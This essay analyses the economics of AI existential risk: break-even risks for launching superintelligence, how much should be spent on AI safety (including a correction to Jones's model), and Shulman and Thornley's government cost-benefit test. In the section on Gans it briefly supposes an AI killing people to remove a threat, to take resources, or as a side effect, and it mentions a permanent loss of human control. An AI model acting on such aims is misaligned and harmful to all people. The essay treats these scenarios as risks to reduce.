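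The argument also assumes that all technology speeds up together, including safety technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace while everything else accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. A society that paused AI could carry on with vaccines, pandemic detection and AI safety research while still getting richer, so the paper does not support the interpretation by 2PM, a business publication, that a pause only adds to the danger.

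### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) does the calculation for people now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may die during surgery but will die without it.

The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A launch with a risk p of killing everyone therefore lengthens the average life if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, so the break-even risk is 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

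These figures value a year of life in the distant future the same as next year. With a pure time preference of 3%, the 97% falls to about 44%. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Later versions of his model include this risk aversion, but only in a mild form. Without discounting, they imply that a person would accept the coin flip if winning gave them about two and a half times their remaining years, which I suspect most people would still refuse.

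Bostrom then assumes that safety improves over time. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die that year and miss a successful launch. About 2.5% of people die each year in the model. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 19%, because another year would then remove only two more percentage points. If the risk halves each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 3%.

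*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays, with the result under 3% discounting after the slash:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none / none | none / none | none / 29 years | 14 / 76 years |
| 10% | none / none | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 / 11.3 years | 13.8 / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 7 / 8 months | 2.6 / 2.6 years | 3.9 / 3.9 years | 4.6 / 4.6 years |

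The best time to pause is probably just before launch. Researchers can learn much more about a dangerous system once they have it to test, so Bostrom expects safety to improve quickly for the first months and then more slowly. In many of his scenarios, it is best to build a testable system fast and then wait a few months to a few years before launching it. A developer would have to hold back an extremely valuable product while its rivals caught up. Bostrom is wary of pauses in practice because work might move to the military or to less careful countries, and computing power might accumulate and make progress more sudden when the pause ended.

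### The unborn and the unwilling

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist. He notes that in 2003 he argued that very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they made extinction less likely. The difference between the 97% figure and the case for a long delay therefore depends mostly on whether future generations are counted.

Jones's planner counts people born later, but discounts the future so heavily that the results exactly match those for a selfish person with a 1% rate of pure time preference. In his formula, the birth rate offsets part of the planner's impatience, leaving a discount rate of 1%. When Jones lowers this rate to −0.45%, giving later generations more weight, the break-even risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with θ at 2. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%.

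That last figure depends on an assumption about population. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the planner accepts the risk for the chance of a much larger population. In a simpler example, the same number of people are born each year, and doubling their lifespan doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%. If the Earth could support only so many people, longer lives would mean fewer births, so the total number of years lived would stay the same and most of the reason for taking the risk would disappear.

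Neither calculation includes what living people want for the world after they die. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that counting life-years leaves out ordinary people's desire for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end.

A break-even risk is also an average, and people who would refuse the gamble have to take it with everyone else. If AI gave everybody 20 more years, an 80-year-old with nine years left would break even at a 69% risk, and a ten-year-old with 70 years left at 22%. A launch at 40% risk would therefore be a good bet for the 80-year-old but a bad one for the ten-year-old. Age does not settle people's views. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

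People in countries that AI did not make richer or healthier would still face the danger of extinction, so their break-even risk is zero.

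## How much spending on AI safety the damages justify

The right budget for AI safety depends on how much each dollar lowers the risk as well as on the size of the damage.

In his 2025 paper, the source of the 180 years of consumption, Jones tries to combine the two. He assumes that companies will build AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. Like Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, he makes the case without relying on future generations. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he tries, and almost 16% in his main one. The 16% figure depends on an inconsistency in how the model counts time, and correcting it changes the figure substantially.

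### The spending rule

Suppose a person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. Extinction may come at the end of the period, with a probability δ(x) that falls as spending rises. If it doesn't come, the person enjoys a remaining life with utility V, which β discounts to the present. Expected utility is

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it brings in extra chance of survival:

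u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c turns the left side into x/c. If s is the share of income spent on safety, x/c equals s/(1 − s), and the right side separates into three factors:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is in years of consumption. Jones fills in numbers he considers low. He supposes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by a hundredth of 1%, say from 1% to 0.9999%, and he sets the risk at 1% and the value of life at 180:

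0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In January 2025 Jones called a budget of at least that size "likely optimal", but by March he had softened this to "could be optimal". In his July slides he gets the same 1.8% with ten times the effectiveness and a tenth of the risk, which suggests that little is known about either.

### The baseline and its results

Effectiveness changes as spending rises, because the cheapest safety measures presumably come first. Jones therefore needs a formula for the risk that remains at each level of spending:

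δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ) + δ₀ × φ × e^(−αx)

The risk is δ₀ if nobody spends anything on safety, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. α determines how fast spending removes that share. Jones calculates α from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a whole year's GDP on safety.

In Jones's baseline, δ₀ is 1% and both φ and ξ are one half. Spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of money gets it below 0.5%. The baseline also sets θ to 2 and assumes that people discount the future by 1% a year and that the danger arrives after ten years. By then a 40-year-old has 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones reduces the value of life by a quarter. Together with discounting, this lowers it from 180 years of consumption to about 120.

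He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
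| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

More effective spending can justify a smaller budget, because less money is needed. The future generation in the last row is as large as the present one, and Jones values each of its lives at twice a 40-year-old's remaining life. Risk aversion matters much less here than for the break-even risk. With log utility, the baseline answer rises only to 18%.

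Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values for the uncertain numbers. On average, the runs justified spending 8.1% of GDP. About 65% justified at least 1%, and 33% justified nothing. When he counted one future generation, the average rose to 18.4%, and when he allowed initial risks of up to 10% instead of 2%, it rose to 20.7%.

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than it brings. Under Jones's formula, the first dollar lowers the risk by αφδ₀, so society should spend nothing if

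u′(y) > α × φ × δ₀ × β × V

For a danger T years away, α is roughly ξ × T. Removing all the removable risk is worth φ × δ₀ × β × V ÷ u′(y), which comes to 0.6 years of GDP in the baseline (the model treats GDP and consumption as the same). The condition for spending nothing becomes

ξ × T × 0.6 < 1

The left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so Jones concludes that society should spend money to reduce the risk. If the money were a fifth as effective, or could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, the result would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1%.

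### Ten years of spending

The baseline result conflicts with Jones's own figures, because the spending costs more than the risk reduction is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. By those figures, removing the entire 1% risk is worth only 1.2 years of GDP, and this budget removes a third of the risk, which is worth 0.4 years.

The model uses an income of 1 inconsistently. It means one year's consumption when Jones values a life at 180, but ten years' GDP when he works out what the spending achieves. The model therefore counts the safety that ten years of spending would buy but only one year of the consumption given up to pay for it. If we count all ten years, T drops out of the condition for spending nothing. The left side of that condition falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best budget in the baseline is zero.

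In the baseline, according to Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That is $31 trillion to save an expected 850,000 American lives, or about $36 million each, compared with the standard value of $10 million per statistical life.

The model does justify heavy spending if the risk is higher. Counting the full sacrifice makes safety ten times as expensive, and a risk ten times as large makes it worth ten times as much. Jones's results for a 1% risk are therefore the correct results for a 10% risk:

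| Initial risk | Jones's method | Counting all ten years of sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP a year | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 46% | 23.2% |

Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk passes about 2.4%. Counting one future generation also justifies spending about 5% of GDP a year on a 1% risk. But in the main simulations, where the risk never exceeds 2%, more than four-fifths of the runs would justify no spending.

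In the book chapter version of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) places the danger in the next "decade or two" instead of the next decade, but still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. That conclusion could still hold after the correction if safety spending is much more effective than he assumes. If spending a tenth of a year's GDP were enough to remove half of the removable risk, the best budget for a 1% risk would be about 2% of GDP a year.

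The rule behind the 1.8% needs the same correction. For a small budget, the rule is that total spending should equal effectiveness times the expected loss. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and an expected loss of $34 trillion, that is $340 billion in total, or $34 billion a year for ten years. In his August slides, Jones settles on a lower figure than his model's, $100 billion, or a third of 1% of GDP, which he calls "straightforward to justify".

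### The Covid comparison

Jones compares AI risk with the Covid pandemic, in which the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed at home to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so he suggests that a similar sacrifice to reduce it may be worthwhile.

The 0.3% is the wrong number for this purpose because it measures the people who died despite the precautions, not the deaths the precautions prevented. In 2020, 4% of GDP was about $850 billion, which was worth paying if it prevented 85,000 deaths. Some of the lost output was also not a payment for safety, since sick people cannot work and a shop without customers closes whether or not its owner is trying to protect anyone.

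The 4% also leaves out later losses. The Congressional Budget Office expected the pandemic to cost $7.6 trillion in output over a decade, more than a third of a year's GDP, according to Harvard Gazette's *What might COVID cost the U.S.?* (2020). But that is a one-off loss, whereas Jones's baseline budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

Jones accepts that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4% of GDP was the right amount. He, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow earlier estimated that avoiding Covid altogether was worth 28% of GDP, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. The gap between 28% and 4% is a reason to doubt that the actual response to Covid shows what people should pay.

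People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, as Chevalier points out, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Safer AI protects everyone, including people who paid nothing, so people and governments acting in their own interest will spend less on it. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, adds that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, while it is less clear what investing in AI safety would involve. The comparison with Covid therefore shows little more than that a rich country can give up several percent of its output at short notice if people are frightened enough.

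### Random draws and real ignorance

Jones's simulations use uniform distributions, which make every value in a range equally likely. For example, the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate can be anything from 0 to 99%, which leaves only a 1% chance that it is below 1%.

A uniform distribution with a middle value of 50% is a strong claim about the effectiveness of safety spending, which nobody has measured. Someone who did not know whether the spending achieves a great deal or almost nothing might think 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 100% equally likely, which would put the middle value at about 3%. The uniform distribution for the initial risk errs toward low values instead, because its 2% ceiling excludes most of the estimates that worried researchers have given.

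Jones also draws the risk and the effectiveness of spending independently, so a high risk is as likely to be easy to reduce as a low one. But if it is very hard to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, the risk would be high and spending would also reduce it less, so Jones's average would be too high.

Each run finds the best budget for a world whose risk and effectiveness of spending are known, but society must choose one budget without knowing them. Averaging the budgets from the runs can still come close to the best single choice. Suppose Jones's baseline and a world where spending achieves nothing are equally likely. By his method, the best single budget is 8.3% of GDP, close to the 7.9% average of the best budgets for the two cases, 15.8% and zero.

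### Evidence that money reduces the risk

Jones's July 2025 slides end with a list of open questions, including what evidence there is that mitigation spending is effective. He offers none. Researchers can test whether a new training method makes a model misbehave less often, but nobody knows how to convert the result into a change in the probability of extinction.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how safety research affects the chance of catastrophe. A company starts out using 50% of its computing power to build stronger models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. It then moves some of the customers' share to safety research, most of it early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14% in one scenario and from 75% to 51% in another. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had over 18 months, or about two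 months' worth.

If a year of those services were worth $100 billion, the company would cut the risk by more than 40% for less than $20 billion. In Jones's baseline, society pays $31 trillion to cut it by a quarter. Gan's numbers come from judgments about risk and a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 5% share for safety is also an assumption. Both models are careful, but their costs differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and no measurement exists to choose between them. A related paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), treats the productivity of safety research as unknown, which seems the honest approach.

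### Whether anyone could spend trillions on safety

A budget of 15.8% of GDP is $4.9 trillion a year. Even 1%, or $310 billion, would pay for 620,000 researchers at $500,000 each, far more people than have the skills. Much of the money would have to go on chips, and safety researchers would be bidding for them against the companies building stronger models. Jones's formula allows for diminishing returns, but it depends only on the total spent, so in the formula a trillion dollars achieves as much in one year as it would over ten.

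Society can spend trillions of dollars on safety without hiring anyone by slowing AI down, because forgone output is also a cost. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year and society delays it by one year. Output in each later year is then about 7% lower than it would have been, a loss of more than $2 trillion a year at the present size of the US economy.

Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. That makes Jones's question harder to separate from the earlier one about how much risk faster growth is worth. For example, a safety programme that delays a cure for cancer causes harm that its budget doesn't include.

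The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper at a conference in September 2025, replied that a dramatic slowdown is the only known method for dealing with the risk from superintelligent AI. He is sure it won't happen, because AI's economic value is too high. He also argues that this value makes the danger smaller than people fear, because people have no reason to threaten the existence of something so valuable to them. Such a threat is supposed to be the reason a superintelligent AI would kill people.

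The argument covers only one motive an AI might have for killing people. An AI could also kill people to take the resources they live on, or as a side effect of something else it was doing. And people can value AI in general while shutting down a particular system, as companies do when they replace an old model with a new one. Gans's premise about value also needs qualifying. Companies press ahead because AI is valuable to them, and they would bear only a small share of the damage from a catastrophe, so their haste is not evidence that the benefits to society exceed the risks. Gans is more persuasive when he asks for more attention to people who might use AI to cause harm before any superintelligence exists, a danger that can be reduced without a general slowdown.

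### Airbags

In September 2026 the economist Justin Wolfers presented Jones's case to a wider audience in the newsletter post "How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?" Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save roughly 5,000 lives, worth $50 billion at $10 million each. Wolfers (2026) writes in *Behind Every Number is a Person* that nobody calls airbags a war on driving. He applies the same reasoning to AI and endorses Jones's 1% of GDP, which he describes as conservative.

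Airbags are an easy case because investigators can count crashes. They know that airbags save a life for about $1.2 million, but no one has a comparable number for AI safety. A member of Wolfers's audience raised a second difference, that airbags don't change how a car drives, while safety measures might make AI less useful.

At the standard price per death, an annual budget of $310 billion breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by one part in 11,000. Ten years of such budgets, or $3.1 trillion, would have to lower it by about 0.09 percentage points. That is about a hundredth of the risk for someone who puts it at 10%, but about a tenth for someone who puts it at 1%. It is much harder to be confident that the money would remove a tenth of the risk.

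*What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers, 2026), a follow-up post, responds to the worry that guardrails would endanger the trillions of dollars invested in AI. Wolfers replies that the investments have "too few zeros" to matter beside stakes he measures in quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. The deaths of all Americans would indeed cost $3.4 quadrillion at the standard price, but the investments should be compared with only the part of that loss that guardrails would prevent. Giving up $1 trillion of investment is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 3,400, and Wolfers doesn't explain why it would lower it that much.

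### What society spends now

In January 2026 Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". His July 2025 slides had listed the amount currently spent as an open question. According to Chevalier, by September 2025 Congress and the president had cut spending on AI risk in the 2026 budgets but maintained spending on asteroids.

Companies' safety research is harder to count. Gan notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to controlling superintelligent AI over the next four years. He also notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If companies gave safety the 5% that Gan assumes, and total investment in AI were the 1% of GDP that Lashkari cites, safety would receive about $15 billion a year. That figure is probably too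 high, since much AI investment pays for buildings and chips that serve customers.

Under the corrected model, the damages justify spending $2.6 trillion a year on AI safety if the initial risk is 5%, and nothing if it is 1%. Justifying a smaller increase requires much less confidence in the model. Spending another $15 billion in one year, about 1/170 as much, is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least one part in 230,000.

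## A standard government cost-benefit test for people alive today

An agency appraising a safety programme would check whether a particular package's benefits exceed its cost, rather than search for the best budget as Jones does. Shulman, an adviser to the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Thornley, an Oxford philosopher, did this for a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They wanted to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophe even if they give future generations no weight.

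### The package and its cost

The package would run for ten years, and nearly all the money would go on pandemics. The US government would develop prototype vaccines and better protective equipment, make laboratories safer, and build a network to check waterways and sewage for new pathogens. It would also take measures to lower the risk of nuclear war, such as removing its land-based missiles from hair-trigger alert. The AI money would pay for research on how to make powerful systems do what people intend, how neural networks work inside, and how to govern AI through rules and institutions.

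| Item | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic defence in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| Pathogen monitoring network | $122.4 billion |
| Larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Nuclear risk | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley use a cost of $400 billion, which leaves a margin of about a quarter. They then work out the benefit:

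| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the risk of a global catastrophe this decade | their judgement | 0.1 percentage points |
| Fall in each American's risk of death | × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
| American deaths avoided, on average | × 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value of avoiding them | × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7% for ten years | ÷ 1.97 | $646 billion |
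| Part that goes to Americans alive in 2025 | × 80% | $517 billion |

The 5/9 comes from their definition of a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world's population will probably stay below 9 billion until 2035, so an average person's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5 in 9.

Shulman and Thornley's other choices are cautious. Their VSL of $7 million was about the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range in 2021. They also treat the whole cost as due at the start and the whole benefit as arriving after ten years. Spreading the spending evenly over the decade would reduce the present value of the cost to about $280 billion.

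The package costs about $1,200 per American and lowers each person's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800, a reduction worth $1,960 today. On Jones's figures, the linear rule overstates what people would pay for such a small change by only about 10%.

The last step in the table removes people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley calculate that 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were alive in 2025. Since they put the same price on every death, counting deaths would be more consistent than counting life-years. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, so roughly 90% of the people living there in 2035 will have been born by 2025. The benefit to them is about $580 billion.

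### The rules for federal spending

Shulman and Thornley took their 7% from the rules for regulations, but their package consists mostly of public spending. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out the rules for spending programmes in *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992). OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) revoked a 2023 edition and put the 1992 circular back in force.

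The 1992 circular also requires a discount rate of 7% after inflation. The Treasury can borrow for ten years at about 1.6% after inflation, and using that rate would raise the benefit to $1.08 trillion. OMB publishes the borrowing rates every year but does not allow agencies to use them in cost-benefit analysis of public investment (OMB 2026).

Taxes cost society more than they raise, because they distort what people buy and how much they work. The circular therefore calls for a second calculation that multiplies public spending by 1.25, which raises the $400 billion to $500 billion. The package still passes comfortably on the full $646 billion of benefits, but only just on the $517 billion that goes to Americans already alive.

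Passing the test would not oblige the government to act. Susan Dudley, who used to run the White House office that reviews regulations, stresses in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) that such analysis informs decisions without determining them, since officials must also consider the law, politics and who gains or loses.

### Less cautious numbers, and a check from medicine

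Shulman and Thornley think a fall of 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1. With a 0.5-point fall, the department's central VSL for 2021 ($11.8 million) and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

This is about 12 times the benefit in the cautious case. The larger fall in risk accounts for a factor of five, the VSL for 1.7 and the discount rate for 1.5. Without the larger fall in risk, the benefit would be about four times the cost. Changing only the VSL in the cautious case, to the U.S. Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million, would raise the benefit to $1.3 trillion.

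Shulman and Thornley also check their result using a price per quality-adjusted life-year. American health researchers often cite a threshold of $50,000, which dates from the mid-1990s. Adjusted for inflation and growth, it would be more than $100,000. At $100,000, the package is worth $412 billion, slightly more than it costs. At $50,000, the package as a whole fails the test, though Shulman and Thornley believe many of its parts would pass.

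The check is weaker than it looks because it counts about 44 more years of life for each American and discounts them all as if they arrived together at the end of the decade. According to HHS, a 40-year-old has only 13.7 discounted life-years left at a 7% discount rate. Using that number lowers the benefit to about $130 billion, and the package fails badly. But health thresholds are much lower than values derived from the VSL. At the HHS value of $1,030,000 per life-year for the same discount rate, the benefit is $1.3 trillion.

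### A test for AI alone

AI safety spending makes up about 3% of the itemised cost, but AI accounts for more than half of the assumed risk. Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord. His book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and he later put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. The chance of at least one of these is 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The risk from AI alone is about 1.05% per decade.

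Shulman and Thornley do not test the AI spending separately. The table below is only an illustration. It keeps their cautious VSL, discount rate and 5/9 share of deaths, and sets the cost at $10 billion:

| Assumed effect of the AI spending | Fall in the risk of catastrophe | Benefit today | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just enough to break even | 0.0015 points | $10 billion | 1 |
| In proportion to AI's share of the cost | 0.0031 points | $20 billion | 2 |
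| In proportion to AI's share of the risk | 0.056 points | $360 billion | 36 |

The $10 billion programme breaks even when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000, which is about 1/700 of the AI risk that Shulman and Thornley assume for the decade. Someone who puts that risk at 1 in 10,000 would need the programme to remove about 15% of it. For anyone who puts the risk below 1 in 65,000, the programme would fail the test on these values even if it removed the risk entirely.

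The AI spending is also far less than Jones proposes, at $1 billion a year compared with $310 billion, or 1% of GDP. The $1 billion covers research and governance but excludes the benefits people would lose if AI arrived later.

A package can pass a cost-benefit test even if part of it would fail on its own. If AI accounts for 56% of the reduction in risk, the rest of the package reduces risk by only 0.044 percentage points, which is worth $282 billion but costs about $310 billion. An agency should therefore appraise the parts separately.

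The pandemic measures can also be justified in a way that relies less on guesswork. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. If pandemics that bad come about once a century, the measures would have to prevent nearly a fifth of them to cover their cost, which Shulman and Thornley consider easily achievable. AI has not yet caused a disaster of that size, so no similar argument can be made for AI spending.

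### A tenth of a percentage point

Nobody has measured how much the package would lower the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They judge that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

That restates the estimate without adding evidence for it. The package breaks even at about 1 in 1,600, and intuition probably cannot distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of how charitable funders might set a standard for such spending, considers randomised trials impossible and recommends using expert intuition only in moderation. It prefers estimates of intermediate results, but nobody can yet convert those into a change in the risk of AI catastrophe.

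OMB tells agencies to use objective probability estimates whenever possible and to recalculate the result with different values for the major assumptions. For this package, the most useful recalculation is the break-even point, because readers can compare it with their own judgement of what the money would achieve.

The assumption that the risk is the same in every decade matters less, because the benefit depends only on how much the risk falls. The level of risk helps in judging whether a reduction is realistic. Cutting a 1.85% risk by 0.1 percentage points removes about 5% of it, and cutting it by 0.5 points removes more than a quarter.

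Even so, a constant risk is a poor description of AI. Ord reached 10% by combining a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Many researchers now expect such AI within about a decade. If Ord's 20% still holds, the risk this decade could be many times what Shulman and Thornley assume, and reducing it by 0.1 percentage points would be a very modest achievement. Other estimates put the danger later. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth*, which makes a similar calculation with a $7 million VSL, uses a chance of extinction from AI by 2050 that is 250 times the chance by 2030. On those numbers, spending this decade would help mainly by making later decades safer, a benefit that a ten-year test leaves out.

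Ord's estimates also cover a different event from the one Shulman and Thornley put a dollar value on. An existential catastrophe can include a permanent loss of human control that most people survive, so his 10% figure may be too high for an AI disaster that kills 5 billion people. His pandemic estimate may be too low, because a disease could kill 5 billion people and still leave enough survivors to recover. The nuclear figure depends on a full-scale war killing at least 5 billion people, mostly through famine, but Shulman thinks famine on that scale is less likely than the research he and Thornley cite suggests.

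Assuming that every American has the same chance of dying does not in itself bias the result, because the VSL is the same for everyone and only the average risk matters. The assumption that Americans would die at the same rate as everyone else is more doubtful. A rich country that exports food might lose a smaller share of its people in a worldwide famine, though the United States would also be a main target in a nuclear war. The package fails the cost-benefit test if a global catastrophe would kill fewer than about 34% of Americans. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, preventing it would be worth 1.8 times as much as it would be if the catastrophe killed 5/9 of people.

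### Saving a life for $5,000

Charities working in poor countries can save lives for far less than any of these figures. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that the charities it recommends save a life for $3,500 to $5,500, according to *Want to help save the most lives possible?* Much of this work protects people from malaria. GiveWell (2017) includes administrative costs in its estimates but warns that they leave out some other costs and benefits.

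A cost of $5,000 per life saved is one two-thousandth of a $10 million VSL. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $2.2 million per American death avoided, or 440 times that $5,000. A critic can fairly ask why anyone should spend that much on a speculative danger instead of on preventing children's deaths from malaria.

The VSL reflects what people would pay for their own safety, while GiveWell estimates what it costs to save someone by the cheapest known methods. Suppose an American pays $1,000 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000. The same money would save, on average, a fifth of a life abroad. That may be a reason to give more to charity, but it does not show that the person overpaid for safety, any more than it would show that they overpaid for a holiday.

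A cost-benefit test compares a programme with what taxpayers would otherwise have done with the money, which is mostly to spend it on themselves. The circular measures cost by the most productive alternative use of the resources, but it also tells agencies to focus on benefits to US citizens and to report effects abroad separately. A malaria programme in Nigeria would therefore score close to zero on the same test, so it would not qualify as the most productive alternative.

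The objection is much stronger against a donor who wants to save as many people as possible, or a government that would take the money from foreign aid. But they should also count everyone the package would save. Lowering the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million people on average, at $80,000 each, which is still 16 times GiveWell's cost per life saved. A 0.5-point reduction brings the cost down to $16,000 each. The AI spending alone would cost about $64,000 per life if its effect matched its share of the cost. If its effect matched AI's share of the risk, it would cost about $3,600 per life, which would make it as good a buy as malaria prevention.

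There are cheaper ways to save lives within the United States too. Shulman and Thornley expect their package to save Americans at a lower cost than many transport and environmental programmes, but airbags save a life for about $1.2 million, roughly half the package's cost per death avoided.

The cheapest ways to save lives are also limited. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. Preventing all of those deaths at $5,000 each would cost $3 billion a year, less than a tenth of the package's $40 billion, and the cost per death prevented would rise long before all of them were prevented. A government that can afford the package could also pay for malaria prevention.

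## How counting future generations changes the figure

Shulman and Thornley's test leaves out everyone born after 2025. Counting later generations can raise the value of preventing extinction by 6%, or multiply it by 25,000 or far more, depending mainly on the discount rate. Whether people who would never be born should count is an ethical question, but anyone who does count them has to choose a discount rate.

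### The share of value beyond present lives

Suppose the population stays the same size, everyone now alive has exactly 40 more years, and a new generation then takes their place. Every life-year has the same value apart from discounting, so a life-year t years from now counts for e^(−rt) of one today. Adding up all years for ever gives 1/r. The first 40 years, which belong to people now alive, come to (1 − e^(−40r))/r. Later generations therefore hold this share of the total:

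share = e^(−40r)

For the United States, with 340 million people at $10 million each, the results are:

| Discount rate | Share beyond present lives | Total ÷ present generation's stake | Loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6% | 1.06 | $3.6 quadrillion |
| 3% | 30% | 1.4 | $4.9 quadrillion |
| 2% | 45% | 1.8 | $6.2 quadrillion |
| 1% | 67% | 3.0 | $10.3 quadrillion |
| 0.1% | 96% | 25.5 | $87 quadrillion |
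| 0%, for a million years | over 99.9% | 25,000 | $85 quintillion |

Without discounting, the total would be infinite if humanity lasted for ever, so the last row stops after a million years.

Assuming that everyone alive today dies in exactly 40 years understates future generations' share, because new people start replacing the old immediately. If ages are instead spread evenly from 0 to 80, the average person still has 40 years left, but future generations' share rises from 6% to 18% at a 7% discount rate, and from 30% to 38% at 3%. The difference is negligible at low rates.

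The discount rate also determines how much worse extinction is than a disaster that some people survive. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, note that the opposite is true if only the current generation counts. In the simple model above, if the survivors quickly restore the population, Parfit is right at any discount rate below about 1.8%.

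### The Ramsey rule and the rising price of a life

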